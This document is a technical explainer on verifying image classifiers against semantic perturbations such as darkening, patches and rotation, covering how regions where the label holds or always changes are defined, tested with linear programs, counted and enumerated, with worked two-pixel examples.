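# Mapping where a classifier's label holds and where it always changes: verification by enumerating perturbation regions

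## The problem: which perturbations keep a classifier's label and which always change it

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits for scanned numerals or the types of traffic sign for a road camera. A trained classifier can do well in tests and still change its answer when the same picture is slightly darker or shifted a few pixels to the left. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove which changes can alter the label and which cannot. Most of that work checks one small range of changes at a time. A harder task is to map a whole family of changes to a single image, such as every possible degree of darkening, and identify which settings keep the original label and which always produce a different one.

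The classifiers here are neural networks that compute a score for every possible label and output the label with the highest score. If x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and f_j(x) is the score for label j, then the output is f(x) = argmax_j f_j(x). Exact methods usually assume a ReLU network, which alternates weighted sums with the "rectified linear unit" max(0, z), a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit is on or off depending on whether its weighted sum is above zero, and every score is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches.

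*Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2023) describes the change to the image by a second function, g(θ, x), which takes an image x and a setting θ and returns the altered image, with g(0, x) = x. To darken an image, for example, g subtracts the same amount from every pixel, stopping at zero. The setting can also be a short list of numbers, such as one for brightness and one for the density of a patch laid over the picture, and g then applies the changes one after the other. The set of all settings under study is the parameter space, Θ, and its origin represents the unaltered image. Changes like these, which have a real-world meaning, are called semantic perturbations.

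Describing the change by a few parameters keeps the problem small. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, but a single parameter can describe all its darkened versions. The older approach considers every image within some distance of the original, pixel by pixel. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, object that a distance large enough to include the results of a camera movement also includes many images that no camera movement could produce. A proof has to cover those images too, which makes the bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

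### One check or a whole map

In the usual robustness check, an engineer picks an image x and a distance ε and asks whether every image x′ within that distance gets the same label as x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard form of this property as argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Verification tools compete on such questions every year. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical instance as one network, one input image, one threshold ε and a time limit. The tool reports that the property holds, reports that it fails and provides a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

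ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on the use of formal methods, distinguishes a closed form of the stability question (does the variation stay under a given threshold?) from an open-ended one (what is the largest stable domain?). A map of the parameter space goes further than the open-ended form, since it is meant to include all the stable domains and the domains where the label always changes.

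Durand and colleagues' results for yaw, a sideways turn of the camera, illustrate the difference. For 100 MNIST digits, they tried to prove that the label holds at every angle from zero up to a limit. The proof succeeded for 76% of the images with a limit of 1°, for 25% with 5°, and for none with 10°. Nested ranges like these bracket the angle at which the proof first fails for a given image. They don't show what happens at larger angles, such as whether a label lost at 6° returns at 8°. A failed proof also doesn't establish that the label changes, because the method's bounds on the altered pixel values are slightly wider than the true range.

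### The two properties and the enumeration problem

Munakata and colleagues define two properties of a perturbation region η, meaning any subset of Θ. The first is classification robustness, CR:

CR(x; η) holds if and only if f(g(θ, x)) = f(x) for all θ in η.

The second is misclassification robustness, MR:

MR(x; η) holds if and only if f(g(θ, x)) ≠ f(x) for all θ in η.

The second name can be confusing at first because "robust" there describes the failure. A region that contains settings of both kinds is mixed and has neither property. Any single setting either gives the original label or does not, so a mixed region can be divided into smaller pieces that are each CR or MR.

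The verification problem is specified by a tuple (f, g, x₀, Θ) of a classifier, a perturbation, one image and a parameter space. The task is to enumerate the regions η_CR and η_MR within Θ that satisfy CR(x₀; η_CR) and MR(x₀; η_MR). This definition does not give a unique list, because every part of a CR region is itself CR, and it sets no minimum for how much of Θ the list must cover. In practice, a useful answer is a finite list of simple shapes, such as boxes or polytopes (shapes with flat sides), that together fill most of Θ. The two properties need different tests, and full enumeration is hard in a precise sense.

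Munakata and colleagues posted this formulation as a preprint in July 2022 and published it in the proceedings of the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2023. They mainly studied whether the pixels that drive a network's decision stay the same under perturbation, and they set out CR and MR as the simpler problem to build on. Earlier researchers had computed ranges of brightness or rotation that keep the label. The 2023 definition treats the regions where the label always changes as an equal part of the answer.

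Both definitions compare the classifier's label for the altered image with f(x), its label for the unaltered image, which may be wrong. Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 4 as a 9. Its CR regions are then the settings at which it still outputs 9, and some of its MR regions may be settings at which it correctly outputs 4. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) describes an extreme case, a classifier that labels every input "dogs" and is perfectly robust.

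### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image of two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Darkening subtracts θ from both, for θ between 0 and 1, and stops at zero:

a = max(0, 0.8 − θ) and b = max(0, 0.4 − θ).

The classifier has two labels, with scores f₁ = 2b + 0.1 and f₂ = a. For the unaltered image the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the reference label is 1. The slope of f₁ changes at θ = 0.4, where the second pixel reaches black, and the slope of f₂ changes at θ = 0.8, where the first does. These points divide the range of θ into three intervals. In each interval, comparing the scores takes one line of algebra.

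| Range of θ | f₁ | f₂ | Label 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.9 − 2θ | 0.8 − θ | when θ < 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 − θ | when θ > 0.7 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 | 0 | always |

The parameter space therefore contains two CR regions, [0, 0.1) and (0.7, 1], and one MR region, (0.1, 0.7). The interval from 0 to 0.4 is mixed because it includes parts of both a CR region and the MR region.

At exactly 0.1 and 0.7 the two scores tie, so the label depends on how the program breaks ties. Munakata and colleagues certify a CR region only if the reference score is strictly higher than every other score throughout it, so neither point belongs to a CR region.

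Label 1 comes back at θ = 0.7 only because f₁ stops falling before f₂ does. As the image darkens, f₁ at first falls twice as fast as f₂ and soon drops below it. Once the second pixel is black, f₁ stays at its constant, 0.1, while f₂ keeps falling until it is below 0.1. From θ = 0.8 the image is entirely black, and the classifier still returns label 1. An engineer who asked only for the largest stable domain would get (0.7, 1], which is three times as long as the CR region around the original image and does not contain that image.

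### What a list of regions adds to a counterexample

In this example, a yes-or-no check of the whole range [0, 1] fails, and the tool might return θ = 0.4 as its counterexample. At that value, the pixels are 0.4 and 0, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, and the label is 2. An engineer cannot tell from this one point that an underexposure of 0.05 is harmless, or whether the failure covers most of the range or only a small part of it.

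Raising the constant in f₁ from 0.1 to 0.39 shrinks the MR region to (0.39, 0.41), by the same algebra. The label now changes on 2% of the parameter space instead of 60%, yet the check returns the same verdict for both classifiers and could return the same counterexample. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in general terms: a network with one small pocket of violations and a network with violations throughout its input domain can both be judged "unsafe". The paper poses the closely related problem of listing all the regions of an input domain where a given safety property holds. Measuring the total size of the violations would distinguish the two networks, it notes, but would not show where the violations are, which someone needs to know to repair a network by retraining. In the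 two-pixel case, retraining would mean adding training images darkened by between 0.1 and 0.7.

The map is also useful when there is more than one parameter. Munakata and colleagues observed that a combination of perturbations often changes the label, even within ranges where each perturbation is harmless by itself. One of their maps, with brightness on one axis and patch density on the other, shows a digit that the network can misclassify when a low-density patch coincides with a moderate change in brightness. Separate checks along the two axes would miss this. They have in mind an engineer who wants to know, before a system goes into use, which shooting conditions are likely to cause problems for a typical image.

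Some experimental evidence supports the claim that regions carry more information than points, though it comes from control systems, not image classifiers. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to mark the states from which a controller can keep a machine safe. This training finds states that the network marks wrongly, called violations, and corrects the network on them. The baseline used a gradient-based search to find individual violations. The new method first enumerated approximate regions of violations, then drew examples from those regions. On a simulated robot arm, the certified set covered 69.87% of the truly safe states with the new method and 49.02% with the baseline, averaged over three training runs. Uniform random sampling did worse than either method and never reached a verified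 result on that task within its budget of 5,000 iterations.

The gains were much smaller on the easier tasks, a pendulum and a unicycle. On a fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the enumerated regions gave a marginally smaller certified set (45.02% against 45.94%, well within the spread between runs). Clement and colleagues attribute this to their use of boxes, which fit the curved border of that failure set badly. The benefit therefore depends on how well the shapes of the enumerated regions match the true ones, and this applies equally to maps of a classifier's parameter space.

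### Sound and complete methods

Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust such a map. A verification method is sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it decides every case, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness a little more narrowly, as reporting every true property as true, and points out that this is easy to achieve without soundness. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples and declares the network robust whenever it finds none will never reject a true property, but it will also certify many false ones.

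In the two-pixel example, a program that tries only θ = 0 and θ = 1 gets label 1 both times. If it then reports [0, 1] as CR, it is unsound. A more careful program might report [0, 0.05] and [0.8, 1] as CR and [0.2, 0.6] as MR, and return "unknown" for the rest. These certificates are all correct, so the method is sound on this input, but it is incomplete. Its coverage, the share of the true regions that the list accounts for, is 0.25 out of 0.4 for CR and 0.4 out of 0.6 for MR. "Unknown" means only that the method has not settled how to classify a region, so an unknown region need not be mixed. For example, this program leaves the interval from 0.6 to 0.65 unknown, although it is purely MR.

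In safety work, a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and the scoring of the 2026 competition reflects this. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an unknown or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer, so a tool needs fifteen correct answers to offset one wrong one.

Even a sound method proves its statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so the order of the additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues deliberately sabotaged networks by building in hidden behaviour that such details of the deployment environment trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed version's output correctly. In an ordinary network, rounding matters most close to a border between regions, where the top two scores are nearly equal. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample extremely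 close to such a border can pass or fail depending on the numerical details of the run.

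## What the two properties require and how hard the enumeration is

One counterexample shows that a region is not CR, but the region is MR only if every setting changes the label. To classify a region, a verifier therefore has to check whether any setting changes the label and whether any setting keeps it. If no setting changes the label, the region is CR, and if no setting keeps it, the region is MR. If some settings change the label and others keep it, the region is mixed, like the interval from 0 to 0.4 in the darkening example. A region that contains the origin cannot be MR, because the unaltered image has the reference label by definition.

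### Enumeration as the computation of a preimage

Every part of a CR region is CR, and joining two CR regions gives another CR region, even if they don't touch. The same is true of MR regions. Every region that contains a mixed region is mixed.

The union of all CR regions is therefore the largest CR set. It contains exactly the settings that give the reference label, c, because each such setting is a CR region by itself and no CR region contains any others. This set is the preimage of c under the function that sends θ to f(g(θ, x)). The union of all MR regions is the rest of Θ. In the two-pixel example, with two labels, the preimage is [0, 0.1) together with (0.7, 1]. Two correct and complete lists of regions can therefore differ only in how they divide the same two sets.

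This makes research on preimages directly relevant. Marzari and colleagues call the problem of listing safe regions AllDNN-Verification. Given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, the task is to return all the inputs in the set whose outputs meet the condition. If the inputs are the settings in Θ and the condition is "the label is c", the answer is the union of the CR regions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) treats AllDNN-Verification and finding a preimage as the same problem, and notes that two groups worked on it independently in 2023 under different names.

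### Two tests for a region where the scores are linear

The tests are simplest on a polytope η where every score is a linear function of θ. Each activation region (a set of settings at which the same ReLU units are on) is such a polytope if the perturbation, like the classifier, is piecewise linear. Munakata and colleagues make the perturbation piecewise linear by writing it as extra ReLU layers in front of the classifier. They can then use linear programs (LPs), which minimise a linear function under linear constraints and which standard software solves efficiently.

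Let s_j(θ) be the score of label j for the altered image. CR requires the reference score to beat every rival at every setting, so the rivals can be checked separately. For each rival j, the verifier solves:

minimise s_c(θ) − s_j(θ) over θ in η.

The region is CR if and only if all these minima are above zero. For a classifier of the ten digits, checking this requires solving nine LPs.

MR requires only that some rival beats the reference score at each setting, and it need not be the same rival everywhere. This takes a single LP with one extra variable, t:

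minimise t over θ in η and t, subject to t ≥ s_j(θ) − s_c(θ) for every rival j.

At any fixed θ, the smallest t that meets the constraints is the lead of the strongest rival over the reference label. The LP finds the θ where this lead is smallest. If the minimum is above zero, some rival is ahead at every θ in the region, so the region is MR. If it is below zero, the classifier keeps the reference label at the θ the LP found. If it is exactly zero, the reference label and the strongest rival tie there.

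The difference between the two tests appears once there are three labels. We can add a third score, f₃ = 0.3 − a, to the darkening example, where a is the value of the brighter pixel. The unaltered image still gets label 1. Between θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.8, the reference score is constant at 0.1, and the leads of the two rival labels are as follows.

| θ | Lead of label 2 (0.7 − θ) | Lead of label 3 (θ − 0.6) | Larger lead |
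|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither rival is ahead of label 1 throughout the interval, since label 2 falls behind after θ = 0.7 and label 3 is behind until θ = 0.6. But at least one of them is always ahead, so the interval is MR. The LP confirms this with a minimum of t = 0.05 at θ = 0.65. A program that checked only for a single rival that is ahead everywhere would produce sound MR certificates, but it would be incomplete because it couldn't certify intervals like this one. If it also reported every region that failed both of its tests as mixed, it would be wrong about this interval.

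Munakata and colleagues give the CR test as a formula but describe the MR test only in words, saying that the reference score "cannot be greater than" the scores of any other labels. Taken literally, this requires every other label to always score at least as high as the reference label. That is stricter than the definition of MR, which requires only that the reference score never exceeds all the other scores at once. The interval above would fail the literal test because label 3 scores lower than the reference label at θ = 0.5.

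For CR, checking the corners of the region can replace solving LPs. A linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner, so if the reference score exceeds every other score at all the corners, it does so throughout the region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to check that a network's output is positive, and reports that evaluating known corners is generally faster than solving LPs. Checking corners is not enough for MR. If the constant in f₃ is lowered from 0.3 to 0.15, the lead of label 3 becomes θ − 0.75. The label still changes at both ends of the interval, to 2 at θ = 0.4 and to 3 at θ = 0.8. But label 1 wins between 0.7 and 0.75, and the LP returns t = −0.025 at θ = 0.725.

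A mixed region is easy to divide once the scores are linear. The settings where a given label scores highest form a polytope, because each comparison between two scores cuts the region along a flat boundary. With K labels, the region splits into at most K polytopes, one CR and up to K − 1 MR, apart from ties along the shared boundaries.

### Why exact enumeration is #P-hard

Each LP is quick to solve, so most of the computing time comes from the number of regions. Results in complexity theory suggest that no general method can avoid this computing time. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, an earlier paper from the group that did the work on safe regions, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of counting the inputs that violate a property. Ordinary verification only determines whether any such input exists. They treated the inputs as discrete to make the count finite, and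 proved that this problem, #DNN-Verification, is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. One example is counting the ways to assign "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true.

The proof turns a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input with the value 0 or 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes

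y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + 1 − x₃)),

which is 0 when all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up its clauses, so with n clauses the output is n exactly when the whole formula is true. If the safety property forbids the output n, each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to one violating input, and vice versa. A fast way to count violations would therefore be a fast way to count satisfying assignments, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

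Enumerating the regions is at least as hard as counting the points in them, because a complete list also gives the count. If the regions are boxes that don't overlap, the count is the sum of their sizes. Marzari and colleagues use this argument to show that AllDNN-Verification is #P-hard. For continuous inputs, they measure volume instead of counting points.

Approximation can be just as hard. Marzari and colleagues point out that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the safe set's size to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an estimate would be zero only if the set were empty, so it would reveal whether a formula has a solution. Estimating the size to within a fixed number of percentage points is much easier, and random sampling can do it with high probability, but sampling cannot reliably tell an empty set from a very small one.

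These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proof need a separate input for every logical variable. A map of brightness against patch density has only two inputs, so the construction above doesn't apply to it, but the number of inputs still matters. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies networks with few inputs. It starts from Multicolored Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph with k colours of vertices contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The paper converts this into the problem of deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output, using a number of inputs proportional to k. Computer scientists expect the exponent in the running time for the graph problem to grow with k. If they are right, the exponent for verification has to grow with the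 number of inputs. Verification can then be feasible for a map with two parameters but infeasible for one with ten.

### How many linear pieces there are

The number of activation regions shows why a few parameters help. A network with N ReLU units has 2^N conceivable on/off patterns, but most of them never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at a single point if there is one parameter, along a straight line if there are two, and across a plane if there are three. For units in general position, the number of regions in d dimensions is

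C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. With 100 units, this gives 101 regions for one parameter, 5,051 for two and 166,751 for three. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can vary independently, every pattern occurs and the count is 2^100, or about 10^30.

Depth can make the count much larger. Each layer can cut every piece that the earlier layers produce, so in the worst case the counts multiply across layers. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that with one input and at least three units per layer, the maximum is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where n_l is the number of units in layer l. Three layers of 32 units can cut a line into 35,937 pieces, while a single layer with the same total of 96 units can make at most 97.

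Typical networks come nowhere near this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a bound on the average over random weights and biases. In a sufficiently large cube of inputs, when N is at least d, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster, and its formula does not include depth.

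Along a line through the input space, a new piece starts only where some unit switches on or off, which happens when its weighted sum crosses zero. For one unit to create many pieces, its sum has to cross zero repeatedly. That takes very steep responses or precise coordination between the weights and the bias, and random initialisation is unlikely to produce either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a companion paper by the same two researchers, adds that networks with close to the maximum number of pieces are fragile, since a small random change to their weights removes most of the pieces.

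Hanin and Rolnick have no proof that T stays small during training, so they tested it experimentally. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units on MNIST and counted regions along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen digit. The average number of regions stayed close to 96, the number of units, and rose only slightly when they randomised some of the labels to force the network to memorise. For regions in a plane, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608. Networks that memorised random points started near that figure and never exceeded it by more than a small factor. These results are good evidence about typical networks, but they do not bound the count for a particular network.

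More recent exact counts agree. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted the pieces along 200 random line segments for each of their trained networks, which had 160 to 384 units. All the counts were far below the worst case, which is about 39 million for five layers of 32 units. For untrained networks with three layers of 32 units, they also counted about 1,150 regions in a square with sides of length 2 and about 12,660 in a cube of the same width, about eleven times as many.

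Training can greatly raise or lower the number of regions. When Qi and colleagues trained the two-dimensional network on random labels, it ended with an average of 4,229 regions for 500 training points and 41 for 10,000. With 10,000 points, the network had failed to form a useful decision boundary, so a partition that is easy to enumerate may belong to a poor classifier.

Yarbrough and colleagues enumerated all the regions of several larger benchmark networks within a bounded set of inputs. The table compares five of their counts with N^d/d!, which approximates the count for a single layer when N is much larger than d.

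| Inputs (d) | ReLU units (N) | N^d/d! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 236 |
| 2 | 1,064 | 566,048 | 280,217 |
| 5 | 300 | 2 × 10^10 | 39,835 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 734 |
| 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,370,164 |

The formula is accurate to within a factor of three for one or two inputs. It is far too high for five or eight, partly because it covers the whole input space while the benchmarks cover only part of it. The last two rows have the same number of inputs but differ by a factor of nearly 9,000, so a network's size is a poor predictor of how much work it takes to enumerate.

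The number of regions is also hard to compute in advance. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting them is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor. They also found six definitions of a region in the literature, which give 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions for one small network with six hidden units. The lower counts result from merging neighbouring activation regions on which the network computes the same linear function. An enumerator could solve fewer LPs by merging such regions, as long as the merged shape is still a polytope.

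In the perturbation problem, N also includes the units that apply the perturbation. Munakata and colleagues added 1,568 of them, two for each of the 784 pixels, to keep the altered values between 0 and 1. Their smallest classifier had only 100 units of its own. But many of the added units create no extra regions. When an image darkens, the units for pixels that are already black never switch, and the units for pixels with the same grey level switch together.

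### Perturbations that are not piecewise linear

Darkening and patches fit the LP tests because each pixel value is a piecewise linear function of the parameters. A shift by a fraction of a pixel also fits if each new value is a weighted average of two neighbouring pixels. Rotation does not fit, because a pixel value can be a nonlinear function of the angle. For example, if an image's brightness is zero at the centre and rises by 0.1 per pixel to the right, the pixel ten places to the right of the centre has the value 1. After a rotation by θ, its value is cos θ, which is not linear in θ on any interval.

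As a result, the scores are no longer linear in θ even where the on/off pattern is constant, so an LP cannot find their exact minimum. A first-layer unit can also switch several times as θ increases, and with two or more parameters the borders between activation regions are curved, so the regions need not be polytopes. Qi and colleagues note that the worst-case product for a straight line does not in general apply to curves, and a rotating image traces a curve through the space of all images. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, however, the average number of pieces along any fixed curve still grows in proportion to the number of units.

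Munakata and colleagues allow any perturbation that a piecewise linear function can approximate accurately enough. In the example above, a straight line between 0° and 10° differs from cos θ by less than 0.004, and halving the interval cuts the maximum error to about a quarter. But the LPs certify results for the approximate rotation, and a certificate holds for the true rotation only if the winning margin exceeds any score change the approximation error could cause. The margin shrinks to zero close to a border between CR and MR regions, so some of the parameter space always remains undecided.

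The alternative is to keep the exact function and bound it. Yarbrough and colleagues do this for a related problem that combines a ReLU network with the smooth equations of motion of a physical system. The network is linear on each activation region, so only the equations of motion need bounds. The program computes a linear upper bound, tightens it with LPs and cuts the area in half whenever the result is inconclusive. Their proof that the method is complete assumes an unlimited number of cuts. There, the network acts directly on the state of the system, so its activation regions remain polytopes. Rotation changes the image before the network acts on it, which curves the borders of the regions, so a verifier that keeps the exact rotation has to bound these borders as well as the scores inside them.

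## Exact enumeration, one linear piece at a time

The CR and MR tests are exact on any region where the scores are linear. A program can therefore map the whole parameter space by finding and testing every activation region. The program needs a single network that takes the setting θ as input and returns the scores for the altered image.

### The perturbation as extra layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) builds such a network by expressing the perturbation as extra layers in front of the trained classifier. The image x is fixed, so its pixel values are constants in the new layers and the perturbation parameters are the only inputs. A verifier can then analyze the combined network over one or two parameters instead of 784 pixels.

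Darkening takes one ReLU unit per pixel. For a pixel with value xᵢ, the unit computes

max(0, −θ + xᵢ),

so its weight is −1 and its constant term is xᵢ. In the two-pixel example, the constants are 0.8 and 0.4, and the two units output a and b. The scores 2b + 0.1 and a then form an ordinary linear layer.

If the image can also become brighter, the pixel values have to stop at 1 as well as at 0. Munakata and colleagues achieve this with two units per pixel. For a value v, they compute

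1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, v)),

which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves the values in between alone.

Their patch is a rectangle with a fixed position and size. Its density is the parameter, which the layer adds to every pixel inside the rectangle. For translation, each pixel's value changes linearly from its value before a one-pixel shift to its value after it, so the layer adds θ times the difference between two neighbouring pixels. The order of the layers matters when perturbations are combined. Munakata and colleagues translate first, then add the patch, then change the brightness, and finally clip the values to between 0 and 1. If the patch came first, the translation would move it too, and the pixel values would contain the product of two parameters, which is not linear.

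Changes in contrast and hue also fit. Mohapatra and colleagues change contrast by multiplying each pixel by 1 + θ, which is linear in θ because the pixel value is constant. They also express hue changes with ReLU units. As the hue moves around the colour wheel, the amount of red stays at its maximum, falls linearly, stays at its minimum and rises again. Four ReLU units reproduce this curve exactly.

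The extra layers also encode that all the pixels change together. Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much this helps a tool that computes bounds on the scores. They changed the lightness of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested a six-layer network. The tool certified changes of 0.001 on average when given a separate range for each pixel, and 0.047 with the extra layers.

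Some perturbations don't need this method because they have finitely many settings. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every whole-pixel shift and every square patch, which took less than 1.4 seconds on average for each network they tested. Trying every setting is impossible for a continuous parameter such as a rotation angle. They point out that even a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° would leave gaps in which the label could change.

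### The breadth-first search

Munakata and colleagues enumerate the regions with a breadth-first search outwards from the unaltered image (θ = 0). The search keeps a queue of activation patterns, which are lists of the units that are on. It starts with the unaltered image's pattern and repeats four steps until the queue is empty.

1. Take the next pattern and build its region. Once the pattern is fixed, every unit's weighted sum is a linear function of θ. The sum must be at least zero for a unit that is on and at most zero for a unit that is off. Together with the limits of Θ, these inequalities describe a polytope.
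2. Find the faces of the polytope. Skip any unit that cannot switch anywhere in Θ. For each of the others, solve an LP that looks for a setting in the region where the unit's sum is exactly zero. If there is one, the unit switches on a face of the region.
3. Flip that unit in the pattern to get the pattern of the region on the other side of the face. Add it to the queue unless the search has already found it.
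4. Apply the CR and MR tests, and file the region as CR, MR or mixed.

The second step takes many LPs because most units do not switch on any face of a given region. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, regions in an arrangement of flat boundaries in d dimensions have at most 2d faces on average. Regions in a two-parameter map would then have about four sides, whereas Munakata and colleagues' smallest combined network has 1,668 units.

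The search can reach every region because the regions fill Θ without gaps. A straight line from the origin to any other setting crosses one face after another, and each crossing enters a neighbouring region that the search will have queued.

This argument depends on how the regions fit together. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, proved that neighbouring activation regions meet along whole faces. They also proved that crossing a face switches exactly one unit if the network is in general position. General position rules out coincidences such as two units switching along the same line.

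Darkening produces this coincidence whenever two pixels have the same grey level. If both pixels in the example had the value 0.4, they would reach black together. Flipping only one unit would give a pattern that occurs only at θ = 0.4, so its region would have no width. An enumerator for image perturbations therefore has to simultaneously flip all units that share a boundary.

### The search on the two-pixel example

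In the original example, with pixel values of 0.8 and 0.4, both units are on at θ = 0. The first region is therefore where 0.8 − θ and 0.4 − θ are both at least zero, which is the interval from 0 to 0.4. The LP finds that the second pixel's unit switches at 0.4, on the edge of this region, while the first pixel's unit would switch at 0.8, outside it. The search therefore queues one neighbour, where only the first unit is on. That region runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and leads to the last one, where both units are off. The fourth combination, with only the second unit on, never occurs.

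| Units on | Region | Smallest lead of label 1 | Smallest lead of label 2 | Filed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 to 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | mixed |
| First only | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | mixed |
| Neither | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | CR |

A region is CR if the smallest lead of label 1 is above zero. With only two labels, it is MR if the smallest lead of label 2 is above zero. The search has visited every region but certified only the interval from 0.8 to 1, which is half of the true CR set and none of the MR set.

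Splitting each of the two mixed regions at the point where the scores are equal, θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, completes the map. Joining neighbouring pieces of the same kind then gives the exact answer, with [0, 0.1) and (0.7, 1] as CR and (0.1, 0.7) as MR.

Munakata and colleagues record mixed regions separately without cutting them. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) make this kind of cut in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* to explain why a control network chose a particular action. They take the inequalities that define an activation region and add one for each rival action, requiring the chosen action to score higher. They then test each inequality by solving an LP that maximises its left-hand side subject to the remaining ones. If the maximum does not exceed its right-hand side, the others already imply the inequality, and they drop it. The same procedure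 would give a short description of each CR or MR piece in a map.

### Two ways to lose a region

A literal implementation of the pseudocode that Munakata and colleagues published for this search would contain two mistakes, though their software may well avoid both.

The pseudocode's first mistake is to drop the face through which it entered a region. Before testing the region, it reduces the polytope to the faces it has just found, but it has skipped every unit whose flipped pattern it had already seen. In the two-pixel example, the last region would lose its lower limit of 0.8 and become the whole interval from 0 to 1. The program would still use that region's scores, 0.1 and 0, which are those of an entirely black image, so it would certify all of Θ as CR. Keeping every face, including those that lead to regions already found, fixes this.

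The second mistake occurs because the pseudocode marks a flipped pattern as seen before checking whether the two regions share a face. It can occur only in networks with more than one layer of units. Suppose θ runs from 0 to 3, one unit switches on at θ = 1.5, and a unit in the next layer has the weighted sum |θ − 1.5| − 0.5. The second unit is on below 1, off between 1 and 2, and on again above 2. In the first region, flipping the first unit gives the pattern "both on", which belongs to the region from 2 to 3. The program marks this pattern as seen but does not queue the region, because it shares no face with the first. When the search later reaches θ = 2, it skips the region, which is then missing from the map. A program avoids this if it marks a pattern only after finding a shared face.

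### Earlier exact methods

Munakata and colleagues credit Jordan and colleagues with the idea of moving from one activation region to the next. GeoCert, the algorithm by Jordan and colleagues, measures the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes. It keeps a list of region faces it has not yet crossed, sorted by distance from the image. It repeatedly crosses the nearest face and adds the new region's faces to the list, stopping when the nearest face lies on the border between two labels. If GeoCert runs out of time, the distance it has reached is still a lower bound on the true distance.

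Jordan and colleagues worked with all 784 pixels, which restricted them to tiny networks. They trained two networks, with 40 and 70 units, to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. With distance measured as the largest change to any one pixel, GeoCert averaged 4.0 seconds on the first network and 1.3 seconds on the second, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 seconds for mixed-integer programming, an established exact method. Neither method finished within five minutes on a network with 60 units in three layers, although GeoCert's lower bounds were higher in every case. A search of the parameter space crosses faces in the same way, but it has far fewer dimensions and continues past the first change of label.

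Another approach starts with the whole parameter space and cuts it up layer by layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, did this for a straight line between two inputs with a method called ExactLine. Along the line, the weighted sum of each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so a single division gives the point where it reaches zero. These points cut the line into pieces. The first layer maps each piece to another straight segment, and the program repeats the calculation on every segment for the next layer. ExactLine solves no LPs and often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

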